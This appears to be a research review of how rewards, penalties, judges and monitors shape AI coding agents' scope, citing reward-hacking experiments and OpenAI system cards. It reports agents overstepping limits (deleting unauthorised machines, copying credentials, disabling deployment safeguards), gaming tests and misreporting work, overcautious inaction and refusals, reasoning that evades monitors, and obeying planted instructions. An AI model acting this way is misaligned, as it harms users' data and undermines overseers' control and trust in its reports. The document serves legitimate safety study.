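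On a set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi also tested where to apply the credit and penalty. Adding them to the rollout's total score, instead of to the relevant action, doubled the number of attempts needed to learn the task. Keeping them after the agent had learned to comply led to long, overcautious attempts, so the method fades them out. Fading them out is safe only while breaking the rule does not raise the success rate. If it does, further training on results can lead the agent to break the rule again.

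Someone also has to write the rules, which Li and Shi list as a limitation. On the file-handling tasks, however, they replaced all their handwritten rules with three general ones, and the agent learned almost as efficiently. These three rules relied only on error codes and on whether a tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) similarly label every tool in a simulated office by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. A program can then check that the user confirmed each irreversible action. On one test set, it found 94 cases where the untrained model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation.

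Kovalenko and Redchych trained models on examples, without reinforcement learning. Training the models to avoid bad actions added nothing to what they had learned from good ones, which supports pairing penalties with credits. But good examples can also teach a model not to act. When the training data included many stock refusals from public datasets, the model learned not to call tools, and its accuracy on one part of a standard tool-use test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Removing the refusals brought accuracy back up to 84.8%.

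### Penalties for unnecessary edits

Developers can also penalise changes that a task did not require. In one example from *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), changing one line fixes a bug, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Both versions passed the same tests. Across 400 small repair tasks, leading models changed about 20% more of the function than necessary on average. Asking them to preserve the original code reduced this to 13% and slightly raised the share of successful repairs. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to make minimal edits. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess to 5% on kinds of bug the model had not seen in training, with a success rate of 78%. Training it to imitate correct repairs instead made it overfit to the bugs in the training data.

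*AiXapply* (2026) describes a reward used to train a deployed model that inserts suggested changes into a file. An edit that differs from the correct one loses 0.25 for each wrong line inside the intended region and 0.35 for each line changed outside it. The reward therefore gives scope more weight than accuracy, but it cannot fall below zero, so changing thirty lines outside the region is penalized no more than changing three.

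Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, multiply the reward for passing tests by a factor that shrinks as the edit grows:

r = (0.2b + 0.4p_old + 0.4p_new) / (1 + 0.33 · D / D₀)

Here b is 1 if the code builds and 0 otherwise, p_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. D measures the size of the edit from the characters and lines changed, and D₀ is the same measure for the human developer's edit. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward roughly halved the size of its edits. The trained model also passed all the tests more often on code written by other models, for example on 19.1% of one set of tasks, up from 16.9%. On code it had written itself, the rate fell from 24.1% to 20.3%.

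About 20% of the trained model's outputs left the code unchanged, and the model sometimes skipped a renaming that the task required. The reward formula helps explain this. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's scores 0.75, while unchanged code scores almost 0.6 if it still builds and passes its old tests. If a failed edit scores nothing, attempting the task has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success exceeds about 80%, far above this model's success rate. The reward therefore creates a mild inaction trap, even though it depends partly on the result.

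### When breaking the rule is the easiest way to succeed

A penalty has more to offset when the forbidden action itself earns the outcome reward, as cheating on a test does. In *Steering RL Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Aria Wong trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, but not that the model could replace this function by defining its own. Before this training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, but training on results made cheating common within about 100 steps. By the end, the model cheated on 79% of new problems. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but replaced the test anyway.

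Wong compared two responses to detected cheating. A penalty subtracted as much reward as a correct answer earned, while screening excluded the flagged rollout from training. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both resulting models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. With imperfect detectors, the penalty usually prevented cheating better. Across all detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At the same detector accuracy, screening harmed programming ability about 2 percentage points less than the penalty did.

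The penalty run that failed used a detector with 90% accuracy. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. A detected cheat lost the 3 points but kept the 0.5, so it scored the same as an honest wrong answer. Since one cheat in ten escaped detection, cheating earned 0.8 on average, and training favoured it over failing honestly. The gate described earlier has the same weakness. A penalty above 3.33 would have removed the advantage, but it would also have taken more points from honest answers that the detector wrongly flagged. Screening failed in one run because the detector removed so many rollouts that the few cheats it missed made up most of what remained.

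These results came from only three runs per setting, and a larger follow-up was less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten runs per setting, trained for twice as long and tried different detectors. Most runs with an ordinary penalty still ended in cheating. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because the simulated errors were random and gave the model no pattern to exploit. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to whether the penalty will work.

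Larger penalties suppressed more cheating, but in one setting with a doubled penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers. Easier problems reduced cheating without any penalty. The model learned to cheat in 60% of runs when it could solve 49% of the problems before training, and in every run when it could solve only 20%. This fits the earlier calculation, since a shortcut adds less reward when honest attempts often succeed.

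Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, compared several approaches on 256 programming projects whose tests had various loopholes. They used the same model as Wong, but first trained it on examples that included cheating. In the repair method, a larger model rewrites the tests whenever a program detects a likely cheat. The new tests take effect only if the cheat now fails and known good solutions still pass. Lu and colleagues then tested each trained model on new projects with their loopholes left open:

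| Response to suspected cheating | Attempts that cheated | Tasks solved honestly within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads the code and the reasoning | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads only the code | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from a program | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Excluding the flagged rollout | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the tests | 0.0% | 46.7% |

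The experiment appears to have had only one training run per method, so the small differences mean little. In both this study and that of Wong and colleagues, models learned to disguise their cheating under some penalties. Repairing the tests avoids that incentive because it leaves the reward for the suspicious rollout unchanged and makes the same trick fail later. But it can only fix flaws in how the tests measure success. If the coding agent discards the user's edits and then writes a correct repair, even a better test of the repair won't reveal the loss.

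### Programs and judges

Li and Shi argue that using a learned judge of compliance "simply moves the gaming problem into the judge itself". They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks where nearly every attempt failed, and penalized breaches flagged either by a program or by a judge that was a copy of the model. The judge caught every breach, but about 6% of its flags were false alarms. Training with the program's penalties ended with 0.38 breaches per attempt and a 33% success rate, compared with 0.94 breaches per attempt and no successes with the judge's penalties. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so Li and Shi blame the false alarms.

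The judge still caught every breach, but the model failed to learn from that feedback, so this result does not show gaming. The program's advantage is also uncertain, because the average success rate and its spread over three runs match what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

In the study by Lu and colleagues, the judge that read only the code is a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim. This judge, a separate model with 32 billion parameters, did about as well as the program even though it wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. False alarms are probably more damaging when almost every attempt fails, because the penalties are then nearly all the model being trained has to learn from. The program also penalised valid solutions, more than ten times as many as real cheats, mostly because slow but correct code exceeded its time limit.

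On balance, a capable and separate judge can enforce a rule, but with less certainty than a program. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, four judges were similarly accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to stay accurate for longer and allowed less cheating. Li and Shi's results suggest that a judge too unreliable to train on may still help developers find problems afterwards. On the airline tasks, the model's judgement of its own attempts predicted failures much better than fixed rules did, but success fell to zero when Li and Shi used the same judgement as a reward.

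Programs can check other kinds of conduct too. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses rules about which tools an agent must call and in what order, and both compliance and correct answers increased during training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) replays every tool call through a program that enforces a written policy. It trains the agent on successful attempts in which the program would have allowed every call, so nobody has to choose the size of a penalty. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for coding agents that includes a tier of behaviour rules separate from the task score.

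Such rules work best when the conduct leaves a clear record. A program can check whether the coding agent asked before discarding the user's edits and whether the user replied. But if the user wrote "sure, clean things up", the program cannot determine whether that included the unsaved edits. Li and Shi found the same limit on the airline tasks, where rules could exclude forbidden changes but could not identify which permitted changes the customer wanted.

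## What happened in commercial coding agents trained to stay within scope?

Vague instructions cause the same trouble in Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent. A request like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy someone's work, according to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for one of its models. OpenAI has trained a series of models to avoid this, and its safety reports show how their conduct changed between November 2025 and September 2026.

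### A reward for leaving the user's edits alone

OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. In reinforcement learning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it added a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent was working, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them.

This is a very simple scope criterion that a program could check by comparing files. OpenAI did not publish the size of the reward or how it was combined with the reward for completing the task. These details matter because an agent that does nothing also leaves the user's edits intact.

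To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A higher score is better.

| Model | Released | Score | Relevant training and prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 2025 | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 2025 | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | Reward for not reverting the simulated user's edits |
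| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | Same reward |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | Same reward, plus instructions to clarify conflicts with the user |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | Added training on clean-up tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 (0.88 when retested) | Training on clean-up tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | Training meant to replace the cautious instructions |

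The first model trained with the new reward improved by 0.05. Its predecessor had improved by about as much, though OpenAI described no such training for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, which improved by only another 0.01.

The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company also added instructions to Codex's command-line tool so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before going ahead. Some or all of the gain may have come from those instructions rather than from the reward.

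The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it had tested and released earlier models with extra cautious prompting, and that it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when that prompting is absent. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from prompting to training but called this a scary place to see a decline. Sol still scored higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the training may have helped even without the prompting, although Sol is also more capable.

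A second score counts only runs in which the model both preserved the user's data and completed the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol each scored 0.44. When these models preserved the data, they completed the task correctly only about half the time. Sol overwrote data more often than GPT-5.5, but their scores were equal because Sol completed the task correctly in a larger share of the runs where it preserved the data.

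### Clean-up tasks

An agent can earn the reward for not reverting edits by reverting nothing, without learning which changes are its own. In a clean-up task, the user asks the agent to undo its own work, so the agent has to separate that work from changes the user or other agents made in the meantime.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08 for preserving the user's work on difficult clean-up tasks at the end of long rollouts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Its predecessor scored 0.18. Yet on the original test, GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 0.88, well above its predecessor.

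OpenAI then trained its agents on this case as well, rewarding them for reverting their own changes while protecting a simulated user's work. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53 for preserving the user's work, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.57. The score for reverting exactly the right changes rose from 0.01 in GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18 in GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.52 in GPT-5.5.

These scores suggest that the older models mostly lacked the skill to tell their own edits from the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex also almost never reverted its own changes correctly, so it had probably lost track of who had changed what. A penalty for losing the user's work can encourage an agent to check before it deletes anything, but the agent also needs the skill to tell whose edits they are.

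### GPT-5.6 and the growth of overreach

Staying within scope involves much more than protecting a user's edits. To find other problems before a release, OpenAI has the new model regenerate the agent's final turn in recorded tasks that its employees gave to coding agents. A simulator supplies the responses of outside tools, and a monitoring model then rates any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only to actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

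In this test GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, though almost always at low severity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on what code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. These are all failures to respect scope, and they increased even though GPT-5.5 had the best score for avoiding destructive actions.

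The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed a similar increase. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It attributes such behaviour in coding agents to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed, which is the opposite of what a scope criterion assumes.

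Three incidents from OpenAI's own use of Sol show different kinds of misconduct:

- A user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed uncommitted work.
- Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the script had simply been given the expected answer.
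- A job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials.

The reward for leaving conflicting edits alone would not have directly covered any of these cases. In the first, asking one question would have prevented the damage. In the third, the agent clearly circumvented a barrier.

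OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. Instructions that emphasised persistence could make the problem worse. OpenAI does not say how it trained Sol to persist, but an outcome reward would tend to encourage persistence, because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to succeed and loses no reward by ignoring an unwritten limit.

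In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. A model can therefore become more honest in ordinary conversation while becoming more likely to exceed its authority in long coding tasks.

### Accident or overreach

That summer, users also reported serious data loss. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two cases. In one, the agent cleared database tables and then said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". In the other, the investor Matt Shumer said Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the bin.

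These reports may describe accidents rather than further overreach. An agent overreaches when it chooses to do something the user has not authorised. In an accident, it means to do something permitted but misjudges the effect, for example by deleting the wrong folder. The virtual machine case is a clear example of overreach, because Sol knew which names the user had given and picked others. The database case looks more like an accident, although the only evidence for this is the agent's own explanation. An `rm -rf` command could be either.

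Whether an agent deletes files deliberately or by mistake affects what training could do. If it deletes files because they are in its way, a penalty can discourage that choice. If it writes the wrong folder name, a penalty helps only by teaching it to check what a command will delete before running it. We can't tell from a few reports how often Sol caused such losses or whether it did so more often than other models.

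Shumer acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to his computer. OpenAI explained when it released GPT-5.3-Codex that, by default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that prevents edits outside the current project. The sandbox would have protected most of his files whether or not the deletion was an accident. It doesn't protect files inside the project, which the agent needs permission to edit, so the user still depends on how the agent behaves there.

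### What OpenAI changed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after GPT-5.6. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other kinds of task. It also trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Astra also worked through many examples of how OpenAI's written principles apply to real situations, including what common sense means for an agent.

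These were only some of the changes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits improvements ranging from the choice of data for the first stage of training to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In a separate announcement, OpenAI mentioned training the model to respect safety restrictions more reliably. The company has not published the rubrics, the size of the penalties or how it detected misconduct during training.

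The tests below compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first three, both models used their maximum reasoning effort.

| Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% | Built after Astra's training |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | Built after Astra's training |
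| Attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% | No training tasks built to target it |
| Harmful outcome in a workplace task | 18.8% | 3.4% | Not stated |
| Level 3 flag in a simulated coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% | Based on past tasks inside OpenAI |

The tests OpenAI built after training Astra are the most useful for judging whether the model learned more than the right response to familiar tests, because OpenAI could not have trained it on them. Similar situations may still have appeared in its training.

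### Blocked actions and planted targets

In the first test, a second model reviews certain commands that the agent tries to run outside its sandbox. The test starts just after this reviewer has blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. The agent can stop or look for a safer alternative, but it fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a bad configuration to get around the reviewer. Astra did neither. Nearly all of Sol's failures were retries, but it exploited the bad configuration in 0.3% of attempts.

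The second test uses restrictions in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of attempts, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the models ran without the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

Both models did much better in the first test, where the message contained an explicit prohibition. After an access error, the agent has to work out whether another route would be acceptable. The tests differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation that its models treat actions as permitted unless someone clearly forbids them. Astra still does this, though it seems to do so less often than Sol.

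The third test creates a much stronger temptation. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. It placed a second flag in the systems surrounding the test, where the model was not supposed to look. Retrieving this flag took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. OpenAI developed the test after earlier models misbehaved while working on difficult ExploitGym problems, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

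Sol made a substantial attack on the planted systems in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of attempts, with an easier but forbidden route to a flag available. As the earlier calculations showed, an outcome reward creates the strongest pressure to cheat on tasks like these.

The result is good evidence that Astra had learned a habit of restraint that held in an unfamiliar setting. It is weaker evidence about the incentives during training, because the test offered no reward. If OpenAI trained Astra on these problems and rewarded it for any flag it found, the model could still learn to attack the planted systems. OpenAI also cautions that little can be inferred about other tasks from two planted services in unusually difficult problems.

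In a related test, the agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, and it could find a simulated message board. Messages there encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of attempts and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so Sol's figures don't indicate how often it would behave this way in normal use.

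### Workplace tasks and the confirmation policy

OpenAI also tested the models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated, and similar items were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has trained its models to follow a confirmation policy that developers can put in the prompt, so it ran the tests with and without such a policy. The rate for each type of harm appears to cover only the tasks designed to test for that harm.

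| Harmful outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

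Without the policy, Sol caused harm more than five times as often as Astra, compared with less than three times as often with it. Users get the policy by default, so the second comparison is closer to what they would experience.

A written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths without any further training. It made little difference for Astra, perhaps because Astra had already learned to ask in most of the situations the policy covers. The policy did not reduce data leaks. An agent can leak data by misjudging who is allowed to see a document, and a rule about when to ask doesn't help if the agent sees no reason to doubt its judgement.

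Sol's results also depended on the test. It had scored 0.98 for financial transactions in OpenAI's ordinary test of confirmations, but it made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time in the harder workplace tasks, even with the policy in its prompt.

The comparison does not report how many tasks the models completed, so Astra may have avoided some harm by stopping more often. It did not have to stop, though, because each task had a safe route.

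### False reports

OpenAI tested the models' honesty with coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as claims to have run a check or to be continuing work in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task required a search but the search tool did not work. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

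The second test resembles the tasks with broken tools that OpenAI used to train GPT-5 to admit failure, so it may be close to something in Astra's training. The coding test covers more kinds of false report and is probably the better guide. Both tests left out the standard instructions against deceptive behaviour that OpenAI includes in its products, so users could see a smaller difference.

### Simulated use inside OpenAI

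The broadest comparison applies the method described above to 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received 34 level 3 flags and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Neither received a level 4 flag.

Less serious misconduct was far more common. Astra had a level 1 or 2 flag in 13.62% of the tasks, compared with 19.46% for Sol. These flags often concern overstated confidence or exaggerated success. Astra still cut corners, even if severe cases were rare.

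One kind of flag became more frequent with Astra, namely searching for credentials. The severe cases that OpenAI published also mostly involve access and permissions:

- Asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.
- Asked to deploy code directly from an unreviewed branch, it changed a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch.
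- Asked to add fake users for testing, it was refused by the normal route and created them directly in the database.
- Asked to set up an hourly helper for failing code checks, it gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

In each case the user wanted the result, but the agent took the access it needed without permission. The second case is less clear because the user had asked for a deployment that the safeguard was meant to prevent. These examples closely resemble Sol's use of stored credentials and suggest that Astra improved less in this area than in avoiding destruction.

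The flag counts also depend on the monitor. In April, OpenAI tested an earlier version, which recognised 97.6% of clear level 3 cases but only 69% of borderline ones. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the reduction in flags could therefore be misconduct that the monitor missed. This is less of a problem for the planted-target and workplace tests because they measure what the agent did. But Astra's reasoning was more likely than Sol's to mention being tested, and outside testers still saw Astra attack forbidden targets in simulations.

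### Which change made the difference?

None of these reports isolates the effect of rewarding good conduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model built with new work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A more capable model may cheat less because it can complete more tasks honestly, as in the experiments where easier problems reduced cheating. This can't be the main explanation for the planted-target results, since Astra solved few of the assigned problems, but it could explain part of the improvement in ordinary coding tasks. Astra could also have learned restraint from better examples in its training data, without any penalty.

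To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model on the same data and tasks, with the conduct reward in only one. Researchers did this with small models in the experiments with destructive commands, but it would be expensive for a model of Astra's size. OpenAI could test the effect of prompting much more cheaply by giving each model the conflicting-edits test with and without the cautious instructions.

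The history before Astra supports one firmer conclusion. OpenAI had been rewarding its coding agents for protecting users' edits since November 2025, but other kinds of overreach still increased in GPT-5.5 and again in GPT-5.6. Whether or not the reward helped protect edits, it did not stop the models from becoming more willing to exceed their authority in other ways.

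## Do models learn to please the judge instead of meeting the criterion?

When no program can detect a breach, a judge has to decide whether the agent followed the rule, and training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. A policy can therefore raise its score by behaving better or by exploiting the judge's errors. Experiments with rubric rewards show models doing both, often in the same training run. Most of these experiments use medical, scientific or general questions, so applying their results to conduct is partly inference.

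### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the reward, and during training a panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and the whole panel disagrees, the judge is probably wrong.

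A better judge using the same rubric cannot reveal a gap in the rubric itself. To look for gaps, the researchers also had the panel compare answers without any rubric. If an answer wins under the rubric but loses without it, the rubric probably omits something important.

The study tested a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of them the whole panel rejected.

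| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that grades 83% of criteria correctly can therefore be wrong about most of the criteria that the policy newly learns to get credit for. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

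The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the errors, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mere mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

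The strong judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

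A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. A model can meet many "contains" criteria by listing relevant facts and adding stock disclaimers.

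This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The panel's judgments without a rubric may also be biased, for example toward shorter answers. But the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims, so such a bias can't explain the whole decline.

### Planting a bias to see whether the policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody has a full list of the judge's biases or knows when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting known biases. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 to the score if the answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, blessings, and self-praise.

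Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, planting one bias in each of eight runs. In six runs the policy exploited the bias, and the total score kept rising while the normal judge's score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the special format on HealthBench. They suggest that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover them in time.

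In the instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116, the format at 301 and self-praise at 478. It found a bias sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so rewarding quality initially discouraged it. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, so ordinary training helped to spread them.

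Self-praise did the most damage once the policy had learned to exploit it. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. This bias is also the most relevant to conduct, because an agent that writes "I followed every instruction carefully" is vouching for its own behaviour. The rule in *Kimi K2* against explaining why an answer is good would penalise the same habit. A real judge's bias towards such statements may be much weaker than a bonus of 0.5, and the policy would presumably take longer to learn to exploit a weaker bias.

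Policies also exploit biases that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring. In one study, the judge tended to approve any answer that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge sometimes accepted.

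### Overviews and long answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports an early case. In initial experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Overviews presumably did well on the checklists because they can mention every required point. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the context.

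Long answers benefit from a similar weakness, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI gives this reason for adjusting its models' HealthBench scores for length. On the main version of the test, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This can reverse a ranking. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9, but GPT-5.5's answers were about 550 characters longer on average. After the adjustment, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5.

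OpenAI describes this length adjustment as a correction to test results, not as a training reward. In training, a length penalty could discourage honest reports, since admitting a fault makes a report longer. At the HealthBench rate, a 250-character admission would lower the score by about 1.5 points, and the rubric would have to offset that by rewarding the admission.

### Why some judge errors matter more than others

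Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic about imperfect judges. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a dozen different judges, and had three leading models score the results. The two low-cost judges they recommend grade for about 99% less than the leading models. Models trained with them scored on average only 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best judge tested, although in one setting the cheaper judge lost 6 points.

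A judge's agreement with the leading models only roughly predicted how well it trained a policy. On the harder HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76 out of 1. Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best policies, but Qwen3 8B, which was the same model as the policy it was training, left that policy worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues did not investigate which errors caused such differences.

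Part of the answer is whether the errors are random. Suppose a judge passes a breach with probability m and flags a clean rollout with probability f, and a pass earns 1. A clean rollout then earns 1 − f on average and a breach earns m, so the difference is

1 − m − f

If m is 20% and f is 10%, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so good conduct still has the higher expected reward, but the policy learns it more slowly. Training favors breaches only if m and f add up to more than 1. The difference, 1 − m − f, equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which set the penalty for a breach in the earlier calculations.

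Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

The formula assumes that m stays the same throughout training. If something the policy can write triggers the judge's mistakes, the policy can learn to write it, and m rises. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with a correct checker. Accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

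The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The model could write "Certainly!" and then work through the sum as usual, but to include "python" it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often a trigger appeared at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Triggers that went with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare.

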